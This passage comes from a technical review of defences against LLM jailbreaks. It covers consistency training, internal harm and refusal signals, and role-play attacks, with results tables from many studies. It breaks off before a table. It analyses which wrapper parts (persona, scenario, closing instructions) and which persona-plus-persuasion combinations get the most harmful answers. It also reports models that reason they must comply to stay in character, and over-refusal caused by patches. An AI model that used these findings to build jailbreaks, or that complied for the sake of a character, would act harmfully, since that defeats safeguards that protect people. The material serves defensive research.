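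The training uses harmful requests, each rewritten with several skills at once, and teaches the model to handle them. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B gave less harmful answers to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several turns, and over-refusal stayed low. The trained open model also resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's o4-mini, with a similar rate of over-refusal. Covering more skills helped more than adding examples of the same ones, and resisting attacks with many parts required training on requests that combined many skills.

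These results are most relevant to new attacks from known families and new combinations of known techniques. An attack from late 2024 may be unseen in training but still use academic framing, which the training covers. This protection is useful because FAR.AI's leaderboard team made many universal jailbreaks by recombining known techniques. The results are weaker evidence about families with no counterpart in the dictionary. A list of 397 general techniques can also describe many attacks after the fact, so the fall in harmful answers is better evidence for the approach than how neatly the list fits them.

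### Consistency training

A developer who can't list every disguise can instead train the model to respond as if the disguise were absent. Let x be a harmful request asked plainly and x̃ the same request inside a jailbreak. The developer first has the unpatched model, with weights θ₀, answer x, and saves the answer y. If the model refuses plain harmful requests, y is a refusal in its own words. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss, which *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives in this form:

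L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(y | x̃)

π_θ(y | x̃) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to the wrapped request, and the sum runs over the wrapped versions. The loss is low when the model is likely to give each wrapped request the same answer it gave the plain one.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with a method that works on internal activity. For the second method, they recorded the model's activity h at each layer l as it read the end of the plain request, which the wrapped prompt often shares. They then minimised the average of

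‖h_θ,l(x̃) − h_θ₀,l(x)‖²

over the layers and the shared words. This pushes the model to be in the same internal state just before it answers, whether or not a jailbreak surrounds the request.

The jailbreaks included role-play, text added before or after the request, and harmful requests hidden in long lists of harmless ones. The training set included only pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs per model. This filter is essential because if the model answers the plain request, consistency training teaches it to answer the jailbreak version too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites evidence from other researchers that consistency training can make existing misbehaviour worse.

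The table shows Irpan and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Preference training used the same pairs but also taught the model to avoid its harmful answer. In the row for older refusals, the target answers came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last two columns show how many harmless requests the model answered.

| Training | ASR on ClearHarm | ASR on WildguardTest | Harmless questions that sound dangerous | Harmless requests worded like attacks |
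|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Consistent answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Consistent internal activity | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training for consistent answers nearly eliminated successful attacks on ClearHarm, but the model also stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless requests worded like attacks. It had evidently learned to treat the wording as a reason to refuse. Irpan and colleagues note that some of their other training settings reduced helpfulness less but also improved safety less. They expect that adding harmless requests worded like attacks to the training data would help, but they left these out to compare the methods on their own. Training the model to match internal activity instead preserved nearly all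 its helpfulness on such requests but gave much weaker protection against attacks.

Consistency training should have a further advantage on a model that already refuses well, because it reuses the model's own refusals, which avoids the style mismatch that Kim and colleagues blame for the failure on Qwen. The evidence for this is mixed. Refusals from the older Gemini model blocked fewer attacks than the newer model's own, but left the newer model more willing to answer harmless requests worded like attacks. On the smaller Gemma 3 4B, they blocked more attacks: ClearHarm attacks succeeded 3.9% of the time, compared with 33.7% when the model was trained on its own refusals.

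Irpan and colleagues tested on a mixture of jailbreaks, only some of which appeared in training, and reported a single success rate for the whole mixture. The fall to 2.9% therefore doesn't show how well the training works on unseen families. Because the combined rate is so low, the unseen jailbreaks can't have succeeded very often unless they were a small part of the mixture.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* changes where the training answers come from. The usual method saves one answer in advance and has the model imitate it. In the on-policy version, the model being trained writes its own answer to the wrapped request at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then grades each word y_t by

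δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | y_<t, x̃) − log π_θ₀(y_t | y_<t, x)

where y_<t stands for the words before it. If the model starts to play along with a jailbreak, it chooses words that are likely given the wrapped prompt but very unlikely for a copy that is looking at the bare request. The difference is then large, and training makes those words less likely. The model thus gets corrected on the mistakes it currently makes, which a saved answer can't do.

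The researchers trained on 100 harmful requests and tested on others. On fixed attacks, both versions of the method reduced the ASR to about 4% or less. The difference appeared when a second model learned to attack each patched model by trial and error, with up to 40 tries per request. The table shows the share of 83 requests that it broke, together with scores on a mathematics test. (The paper gives inconsistent figures for the saved-answer version, and these come from its detailed results.)

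| Model | ASR, untrained | ASR, saved answers | ASR, on-policy | Maths, untrained | Maths, saved answers | Maths, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.0% | 16.9% | 0.0% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 12.0% | 1.2% | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

The on-policy results are impressive for an adaptive attack, although the attacker was a small model and 83 failed attacks still leave a true success rate of about 4% possible. The zero for saved answers on gpt-oss-20b is less convincing, because a model that can no longer do mathematics may also be unable to give useful harmful answers. The saved-answer runs used a learning rate ten times as high as the on-policy runs, which may account for some of the damage. The researchers also report more over-refusal from saved answers on gpt-oss-20b, but give no rate.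 On-policy training had side effects too. Qwen3-8B lost more than 20 points in mathematics, and the share of formatting instructions that Qwen3-4B followed fell from 84.3% to 68.4%.

All the attacks here, in both training and testing, used role-play or other invented scenarios. The harmful requests in the test were new, but the type of attack was the same, so the near-zero rates are not evidence of how the model handles requests written in cipher or in the past tense. The section on new personas covers whether consistency training carries over from one persona to another.

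### Whether jailbreak families share a mechanism

If all jailbreaks worked by disturbing the same thing inside a model, training against one family could in principle protect against the rest. Two studies of internal activity seem to conflict on whether jailbreaks do work this way.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the internal activity of five open models to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed. For attack methods included in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate on all five models and over 80% accurate on three. The researchers then left one of the ten most successful methods out of training at a time and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy mostly fell below 70%, and accuracy on many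 methods was worse than guessing. The main exception was a Mistral model with no specific safety training. The researchers conclude that different methods exploit different features of the prompt.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by changing the model's activity instead of reading it. For each type of jailbreak, they subtracted the model's activity at the end of a plain request from its activity at the end of the same request wrapped in the jailbreak, and averaged the difference over 282 requests. The resulting direction represents what that type of jailbreak does to the model. They then subtracted this direction from the model's activity while it responded to other types of jailbreak that had previously succeeded.

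On Vicuna 13B, a direction taken from a single jailbreak type cut the average success rate from 100% to between 0% and 13%, depending on the type. On Qwen1.5 14B, every direction brought it to 1% or less. A random direction of the same size left the rate at 66% on Vicuna and 61% on Qwen, so disruption alone can't explain the effect. A direction taken from gibberish suffixes also worked against readable prompts such as role-play. What the directions share seems to be largely a weakening of the model's harm signal. When Ball and colleagues removed that component from the directions, the average success rate on Vicuna 13B rose from 2% to 48%.

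The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions because they address different questions. Kirch and colleagues asked which attempts succeed, while Ball and colleagues asked what makes a successful attempt fail. All jailbreaks could weaken the harm signal even if the success of each attempt depended on something specific to its method. Ball and colleagues' data fit this explanation, because the jailbreaks that weakened the signal most were not the most successful. A probe that reads a shared signal can also fail on a new method because its cut-off is wrong for that method. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

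Ball and colleagues left out Base64, a letter-substitution cipher and many-turn attacks, the jailbreaks most likely to work differently from the rest. In the earlier measurements by Chua and colleagues, disguising a request as code weakened both the refusal signal and the harm signal, which gives some reason to expect a difference.

Kirch and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that a detector or a set of refusals built from one jailbreak family will work on another. Ball and colleagues' result offers some hope that a patch which restores the harm signal could work on families the developer has never seen. But they restored the signal by editing the model's internal activity during each answer, which lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points. Ordinary refusal training doesn't make a model use the shared signal when a cue in the wording is enough, and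 Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the model often uses the cue. Consistency training on internal activity comes closest to a patch that restores the signal, but on Gemini it gave the weakest protection of the methods Irpan and colleagues tried. The shared mechanism is a good reason to look for broad patches, but developers still need to test them on held-out families.

### Robustness after later fine-tuning

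A patch may also weaken when the developer or a customer trains the model on something unrelated, since even harmless training data can make a model easier to jailbreak. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, examined how much this depends on the training objective. They fine-tuned small open models on 25,000 to 800,000 tokens of mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity data, then tested them with five fixed jailbreaks, including DAN, another role-play prompt and translation into Zulu.

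The study compared six training objectives. The first three were supervised fine-tuning; DPO, a form of preference training; and ORPO, which combines the two. The fourth, KL regularisation, penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. In the fifth, inoculation prompting, some training prompts openly ask for bad behaviour, so that the model associates such behaviour with being asked for it. The sixth marks training examples with a control word that the developer also supplies when the model is in use.

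With up to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of objective made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR). From about 200,000 tokens, the ASRs diverged. On Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the ASR of the DAN jailbreak rose fastest under supervised fine-tuning and preference training. ORPO had the lowest average ASR at 800,000 tokens, at 8.7%, but the model solved only 60.0% of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, the average ASR was slightly higher, at 9.3%, and the model solved 73.5% of the problems.

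The advantage is easy to overstate. Averaged over all amounts of training, the ASR after mathematics training was 6.8% for ORPO, 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% for KL regularisation. KL regularisation had the worst average of any objective on mathematics, even though Vennemeyer and colleagues credit it with limiting the growth in vulnerability. On the other three subjects, every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. ORPO was also helped by unsafe answers marked as bad in its training data, which supervised fine-tuning lacked. Preference training used such answers too and still made the model more vulnerable, so they can't fully explain ORPO's result.

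Vennemeyer and colleagues started from models that had their original safety training but no patch against a particular jailbreak. Later fine-tuning might weaken a narrow patch made from a few hundred examples faster than it weakens a model's general tendency to refuse, or the patch might survive because the new training data doesn't include the wording that triggers it. A developer can find out by rerunning the same attacks after each round of fine-tuning and comparing the results with the patched model's original scores.

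## Why role-play attacks respond to patches differently

OpenAI had blocked most of the well-known DAN prompts by November 2023, but role-play attacks in general still work. In the latest MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template prompts were among the most effective attacks. *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) reports that every model tested except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now long out of date, was very susceptible to storytelling attacks.

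Four features of role-play could explain why it outlasts its best-known prompts:

- The harmful request stays readable, so the prompt contains no strange text for a filter to detect.
- Developers train models to play roles, so a model that follows the prompt is doing something it was trained to do.
- Harmless role-play has the same form as the attack, so blocking the form affects ordinary users.
- The supply of characters and scenes has no limit.

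### A readable request

A readable request should help the defender, because the model has a fair chance of recognising the harm in it. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) examines what happens to that recognition when a role-play wrapper (the persona, scenario and instructions) surrounds the request.

The experiment used four role-play wrappers, which are prompts placed around a request that have the model play a threat analyst, a military intelligence colonel, a security tester taking part in an exercise, or a historian of security breaches. The 920 harmful requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each was paired with a harmless request written to match its topic, grammar and kind of output. Putting both requests in the same wrapper holds the role-play constant, so any difference in the model's internal activity should come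 from the harm in the request.

The four main models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Depending on the model and the collection, they refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests asked plainly, and between 0% and 10.4% on average inside the wrappers.

To measure the harm signal, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the model's activity over many requests and took the difference between harmful and harmless ones. Let r be that difference for plain requests and δ the difference for the same requests in a wrapper. Both are long lists of numbers. The share of the plain signal that remains in the wrapper is

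(δ · r) / (r · r)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as it was for plain requests, in the same direction. A score of 0 means that nothing is left in that direction.

They calculated this score at two places in the prompt. Harmfulness retention (HR) is the score over the words of the request, and refusal transfer (RT) is the score over the markers at the end of the prompt that cue the model to answer. They used only requests that the model refused when asked plainly, and compared those it stopped refusing once wrapped with those it still refused. The table gives the range across three models, with values averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. Qwen3-14B is missing because it never refused a wrapped request, so there was no second group to compare.

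| Requests | HR, refusal lost | HR, refusal held | RT, refusal lost | RT, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

The harm signal kept most of its strength at the request itself, whether or not the jailbreak worked. By the start of the answer, it had weakened in both groups, but more so when the jailbreak worked. Chowdhury and colleagues call this safety-relay attenuation.

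The high HR scores are less surprising than they look because these models read from left to right, so instructions that come after the request can't change the activity on the request. The comparison between lost and held refusals is better evidence, and its result persisted when Chowdhury and colleagues used the same reference for both groups and excluded wrappers with few refusals.

Another weakness of the original comparison is that the Llama and Qwen models received a system message telling them they were helpful assistants with the plain prompts but not with the wrapped ones. Part of the fall in refusals may therefore come from the missing message. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so its two conditions differed only in the wrapper. It showed the same pattern, with an RT on AdvBench of 0.11 where the refusal was lost and 0.26 where it held.

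All four main models are small, and four wrappers are a narrow sample of role-play, but the pattern also appeared in two further tests. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 2.5% of plain AdvBench requests and 34.2% of those in the security-test wrapper, and its RT was again lower where the wrapper worked. Automatically written role-play prompts succeeded on 46% to 62% of 50 requests, depending on the model, and the internal measurements were similar. Nobody has published such measurements for a leading closed model.

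Chua and colleagues similarly found that successful DAN prompts left the harm signal active but suppressed the refusal signal, whereas rewording and code both weakened the harm signal. But Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks in general weaken the harm signal. They measured it at the end of the prompt, close to where Chowdhury and colleagues also saw it fade, so the results may not conflict.

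A patch that teaches the model to recognise more harmful requests is unlikely to stop role-play attacks, because the model already recognises many of the harmful requests in these attacks and still fails to refuse them.

### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each wrapper into three parts: a persona, which defines who the model is and what its assignment is; a scenario, which introduces the request as part of a situation; and closing instructions, which set the task, the rules and the format of the answer. They tested all eight combinations, from the bare request to the full wrapper, on 457 harmful requests, this time keeping the system message the same. The table averages Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over the four wrappers and both collections. Answers that were neither harmful nor refusals make up the rest.

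| Parts around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona, the scenario and the closing instructions each did little alone, but any two together got harmful answers to at least half of the requests. When Chowdhury and colleagues included Qwen3-14B in the average, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points. Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, while adding the persona to both raised it by only 12.4.

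Suppose a developer trains the model to refuse whenever one of these personas appears, and the training works perfectly. An attacker who deletes the persona but keeps the scenario and closing instructions still gets harmful answers to about 66% of requests, compared with 80% before the patch and 14% with no wrapper. A patch that makes the model ignore the persona would do no better. Patching only the scenario or only the closing instructions would leave a rate of about 50%. The rate comes close to the bare request's 14% only when two of the three parts are gone, so both the training examples and the test for a role-play patch should include wrappers with parts missing.

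This calculation assumes that a patch deletes text, which retraining doesn't do. A model trained to refuse one persona might also become more sensitive to the underlying request, and the patch would then generalize more widely than the table suggests.

The persona's effect is small, and it is also the least certain of the three. The judge marked 9,302 of the experiment's 58,496 answers as uncertain. If these and the answers it put in neither category were all relabelled in the least favourable way, the scenario would still raise the rate of harmful answers by at least 9.9 points, and the closing instructions by at least 17.9. Depending on how the same answers were relabelled, the persona's effect could be anywhere from a fall of 26.5 points to a rise of 46.3.

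The personas were also respectable professionals with a reason to discuss dangerous subjects. A villain persona may contribute more, as invented villain names did in tests by Collu and colleagues.

### Personas that strengthen other attacks

The same dependence on context appears in a study of personas placed in the system prompt. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed short character descriptions not tied to any particular harmful request. They tested these descriptions alone and together with existing attacks, including one that rewrites the request persuasively. These are their results on 520 AdvBench requests.

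| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, refusals | GPT-4o-mini, harmful answers | GPT-4o, refusals | GPT-4o, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (asked plainly) | 98.7% | 4.8% | 99.2% | 3.7% |
| Persona | 1.3% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Persuasion | 59.8% | 48.1% | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Persona and persuasion | 0.8% | 68.1% | 0.8% | 71.2% |

With the persona alone, the models almost stopped refusing but gave hardly any more harmful answers. They stayed in character and avoided the substance of the request. The persona would therefore look like a nearly perfect jailbreak if scored by refusal phrases, but harmless if scored by harmful content. It also adds 17 to 20 points to a persuasion attack, which neither score would predict.

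Zhang and colleagues summarise their findings as a 50–70% cut in refusals and a 10–20% increase in the success of other attacks. The first figure roughly matches how a persona developed on GPT-4o-mini performed on two other models. On 1,200 prompts from another benchmark, TrustLLM, the persona lowered refusals by 72 percentage points on GPT-4o and 51 on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered them by only 19.

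On AdvBench, adding the persona to the persuasion attack raised Llama's harmful answers from 49.3% to 80.5%, even though Llama still refused 87.5% of requests with the persona alone. A developer who tested the persona by itself would have seen little reason to patch it.

There were exceptions. On GPT-4o, adding the persona to one set of machine-varied jailbreak templates slightly lowered their success on TrustLLM. A different persona, chosen because it produced harmful answers, got such answers from GPT-4o-mini on 45.1% of TrustLLM prompts, compared with 22.5% without a persona, but it did not strengthen the persuasion attack. Some personas therefore work as jailbreaks on their own, while others mainly remove the refusals that would have stopped another attack.

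Defences written into the prompt helped only partly. A sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to adopt a bad persona raised GPT-4o's refusal rate on AdvBench from 0.8% to 48.5%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 1.3% to 5.0%. Paraphrasing the persona before the model read it restored refusals to between 22% and 30% on the two models, so the effect depended partly on the persona's exact wording, though a large part of it remained after paraphrasing.

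### Restoring the lost refusals

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the weak harm signal at the start of the answer helps cause a successful jailbreak or is only a side effect of one. They edited the model's activity at that point and left the prompt unchanged. For requests where the wrapper had removed the refusal, they added back the missing part of the signal, r − δ. With the best settings, the model then refused up to 100% of the harmful requests. Removing the signal from plain requests made the model fail to refuse as many as 96.8% of them.

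Those figures show that the activity at the start of the answer can control refusal, but they overstate how well a repair would work, because the researchers built the edits from the same requests they tested them on and then picked the best settings. Even with these advantages, the best edit for Qwen3-14B in the military wrapper raised refusals by only 0.2 points.

In a second experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues used separate requests to build and test an edit, although most of the test requests had appeared in earlier analyses. They calculated how the scenario changes the model's average activity at the start of the answer, then subtracted a multiple of that change. They applied the same edit to harmless requests. The table shows the changes in percentage points on 258 pairs of AdvBench requests, averaged over the military and security-test wrappers. Every case included the closing instructions.

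| Model | Harmful answers, no persona | Harmful answers, with persona | Refusals of harmless requests, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | −14.1 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | −68.1 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | −10.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

The more the edit reduced harmful answers, the more harmless requests the models refused, because it had made them more inclined to refuse anything in the wrapper. The edit also had much less effect on three of the models when the persona was present, so a patch developed on one version of a wrapper may be weak against a fuller version.

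Gemma's 87.4-point change overstates the harm to users. Before the edit, only 9.3% of its answers to harmless requests in the military wrapper were useful, and most were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. After the edit, it refused nearly every harmless request but often offered a safe alternative, and the share of answers with useful content rose to about 44%. A refusal count alone doesn't measure that improvement, though a model that refuses nearly every harmless request is still unfit for release.

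A narrower edit largely avoided the rise in refusals of harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found three attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) that were responsible for much of the scenario's effect. They replaced these heads' output with their output for the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points. This edit probably did better because each harmless request received output from its own scenario-free version, which was also harmless, whereas the average edit pushed every request in the same direction.

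The narrow edit is far from being a patch. It requires running the model a second time on the prompt without the scenario, so something would first have to identify which words make up the scenario. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the edit with only one wrapper on one model. Only 14.3% of Llama's answers to the harmless requests were useful before the edit, so the test can't show that the edit preserves useful answers.

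Chua and colleagues built a repair into the model's weights. Their method, HARC, trains the harm signal and the refusal signal to appear together. If a_harm and a_ref are the strengths of the two signals on a harmful prompt, and m is a minimum strength, training reduces

max(0, m − a_harm) + max(0, m − a_ref)

which is zero only when both signals reach the minimum. On harmless prompts, training penalises either signal for being active at all. The same rules apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, because the model often recognises harm once it has started writing.

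HARC cut the average attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and over-refusal fell below that of the original models. The harmless examples are probably much of the reason HARC avoided the result of the edits that made Gemma refuse nearly everything. But the average covers four kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was on role-play. HARC also took its harmless prompts from ordinary chat, which is a weaker check than using harmless requests inside a role-play wrapper.

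### Training to stay in character

Wei and colleagues explained role-play jailbreaks as a conflict between following instructions and staying safe. If they were right, an attack's success should depend on what the character would do. Qin, Lian and colleagues tested this in *Knowing-but-Doing* (2026) with 80 characters in four moral groups of 20: heroes, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. They gave each character five harmful tasks that suited it, 400 cases in all, and rewrote each task as a scene. The tasks already used persuasion, which is why many succeeded even without a character. The table shows the attack success rate.

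| Model | No character | Heroes | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 14.0% | 27.3% | 70.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro-Character | 61.8% | 25.0% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 76.5% |
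| CoSER-8B | 3.9% | 12.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |

Most models were less likely to give a harmful answer when playing a hero than when playing no character, and more likely when playing a villain. With no character involved, Qwen3-32B complied with 60% of the heroes' tasks and 60% of the villains' tasks, so the heroes' lower rate isn't explained by easier tasks.

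Models' willingness to help rose most sharply between characters who were flawed but good and those who were egoists, a group that includes charming rogues such as Han Solo and Jack Sparrow. Most models were about as willing to help when playing a rogue as when playing a villain. A patch trained only on villains could therefore miss many of the characters that make models more willing to help.

The persona had a larger effect here than in the study by Chowdhury and colleagues. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the villain's identity added 29 points and rewriting the task as a scene added another nine. The tasks' built-in persuasion may account for some of this, since personas also strengthened persuasion in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. On CoSER-8B, by contrast, villains succeeded on only 3% of the original tasks, but on 40% after Qin and colleagues rewrote them as scenes.

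Of the two models built for role-play, Doubao-1.5-pro-Character was about as vulnerable as the general models, and CoSER-8B was much less vulnerable. This suggests that vulnerability depends less on specialised role-play training than on how readily a model lets a character's values decide its answer. The comparison is rough, because the models also differ in size and safety training.

Four of the models show their reasoning before they answer. When they played villains, their reasoning described the request as harmful or against the rules in 54% to 93% of cases. gpt-oss-20b had the highest rate and nearly always went on to refuse, often by dropping the character. The other three usually complied. Qwen3-32B's reasoning described the request this way in 66% of cases and its answer was harmful in 86%, so both must have happened in at least 52%. The minimum overlap is 47% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and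 28% for Qwen3-8B.

In about nine cases out of ten, the reasoning of these three models included the argument that the model had to comply to stay true to its character. Fewer than one in ten included the argument that the scene was only fiction. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what drives a model, but a judge that saw only the reasoning predicted whether the model would comply with 93.5% agreement. The finding also fits the internal measurements, in which the harm signal was still strong at the request. Reasoning also did little to protect Qwen3-14B in the tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, where the model gave harmful answers to 91.1% of wrapped AdvBench requests with reasoning turned on and 97.4% with it off.

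Qin and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a patch for Qwen3-8B. They trained the model on 180 examples in which the character feels pressure to comply, checks whether the harm would be real, rejects the argument from consistency and refuses in character. For instance, a thief might turn down a job out of professional pride. They also included harmless role-play in the training data to preserve the model's ability to converse.

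The in-character patch cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 8.6% on new cases with characters seen in training. The rate also fell from 7.8% to 4.4% on characters left out of training, but this is weak evidence because it was already low. Two models trained on general safety reasoning did about as well on the unseen characters, and one of them blocked more persuasion attacks. The in-character patch had its clearest advantage on role-play prompts from SORRY-Bench, another safety test. It scored 0.91 out of 1 for staying in character, while a general safety model with a nearly identical attack success rate scored 0.43.

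The conflict can also make the acting worse. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from which Qin and colleagues took their characters, found that safety training gets in the way of playing a convincing villain. A developer who wants both safe answers and believable villains has to teach the model to separate a character's manner from its willingness to help with real harm.

Some researchers use role-play as a defence, relying on the same tendency to act in character that makes villain roles dangerous. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for attacks in the JailbreakBench test from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) proposes training a safe role into the model's weights, so that the role doesn't depend on a prompt.

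### Harmless role-play and the supply of characters

DAN was easy to block because its wording has almost no innocent use. A system can refuse any message that introduces a character without rules, and this will inconvenience few people. The patched GPT-3.5 did roughly that.

A prompt that casts the model as a threat analyst writing a report is harder to block, because real security staff write such reports as part of their job. Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 refused no more than 2.2% of the harmless requests in any of Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers, as a developer would want. But they also refused few of the harmful requests, and a filter that relied on the wrapper alone could not block those without blocking the harmless ones too.

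Models can give harmful answers even when asked only for an analysis. Chowdhury and colleagues changed one sentence of a wrapper so that it asked Llama-3.1-8B either to explain how to carry out an activity or to analyse it. The model refused every request to explain, but gave harmful answers to between 53% and 81% of the requests to analyse, depending on the wording. They used only 32 requests, chosen partly for how the model had responded before, so the percentages won't hold in general. The higher rate of harmful answers to analysis requests is still a problem for patches, because such requests are usually legitimate.

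The judge rated 31.4% of Llama's answers to harmless requests as harmful when the requests were surrounded by the scenario and closing instructions of the security-test wrapper. The wrapper may have led Llama to produce dangerous material that nobody had asked for, or the judge may have misclassified defensive advice as an attack. Testers who use wrapped harmless requests to measure over-refusal should therefore read some of the answers as well as counting refusals.

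The best explanation for why role-play attacks keep working after their best-known prompts are patched is that attackers can invent new characters indefinitely and most new characters are harmless. Either feature would be manageable alone. Attackers can also invent new ciphers indefinitely, for example, but few people have an innocent reason to send a chat model a message in an unfamiliar cipher, so a developer can treat all such messages with suspicion.

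Zhang and colleagues' results show that testing a fixed list of characters can greatly underestimate a model's vulnerability to personas. They began with 35 characters from novels and films, the most effective of which lowered GPT-4o's refusals on AdvBench only from 99.2% to 93.7%. A developer who tested all 35 might have concluded that the model was safe from personas, but the one they later developed lowered refusals to 0.8%. The position of the character in the prompt also mattered. On GPT-4o-mini, the lowest refusal rate for any of the 35 was 47.5% in the system prompt, 62.7% at the start of the user's message and 84.8% at the end.

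Nobody can list in advance every character an attacker might ask a model to play, so a lasting patch has to make the model's refusals independent of the character. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) uses persona-invariant training for this purpose.

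## Whether refusing known jailbreak personas carries to new ones

With any role-play patch, a model can learn to refuse all the harmful requests in its training data without learning to refuse harm. Persona-invariant training addresses this problem. Suppose the crooked pharmacist is named Silas, and a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests made to him. Each training prompt contains his name, the jailbreak's wording, a character with no scruples and a harmful request. A model that refused in response to any one of these features would fit the training data perfectly.

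### Four things the model could have learned

- **The name.** The model refuses whenever the prompt mentions Silas.
- **The wording around the name.** The model refuses when it meets phrases from the jailbreak, such as the sentences about the pharmacy or the order to stay in character.
- **The idea of a character without limits.** The model refuses to play anyone who sounds willing to help with anything.
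- **The harm in the request.** The model refuses because the request is harmful, whoever it is playing.

Four test prompts can tell these apart. In the table, the new character is a smuggler whose prompt the tester wrote from scratch.

| What the model learned | Harmful request, Silas's description under a new name | Harmful request, new unscrupulous character | Harmless request to Silas | Harmless request to a gardener called Silas |
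|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| The wording | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| A character without limits | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| The harm | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | Answers |

The last two rows differ only on a harmless request, so a tester who sends only harmful requests to villain personas can't tell whether a model recognises harm or just refuses to play villains. A model that just refuses villains wouldn't help novelists write them. It would also probably still comply with a harmful request when the persona is respectable, like the threat analyst in one of the wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues tested.

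Real models will learn mixtures, so a test should measure refusal rates rather than look for a yes-or-no result. The patched GPT-3.5 came closest to the second row. It refused to do harmless sums when they were placed inside known jailbreak prompts, and paraphrasing those prompts made them partly effective again.

### Refusals that attach to harmless wording

Refusal training can easily teach a model to react to the harmless parts of a prompt. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove only the harm from harmful training requests. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then wrote three variations of each harmless version, each more distant than the last, and the most distant dropped details such as the cabinet.

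The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused these harmless requests before and after it was trained to refuse the harmful originals. The model was an "uncensored" version that rarely refused requests before this training. In the last column, harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training.

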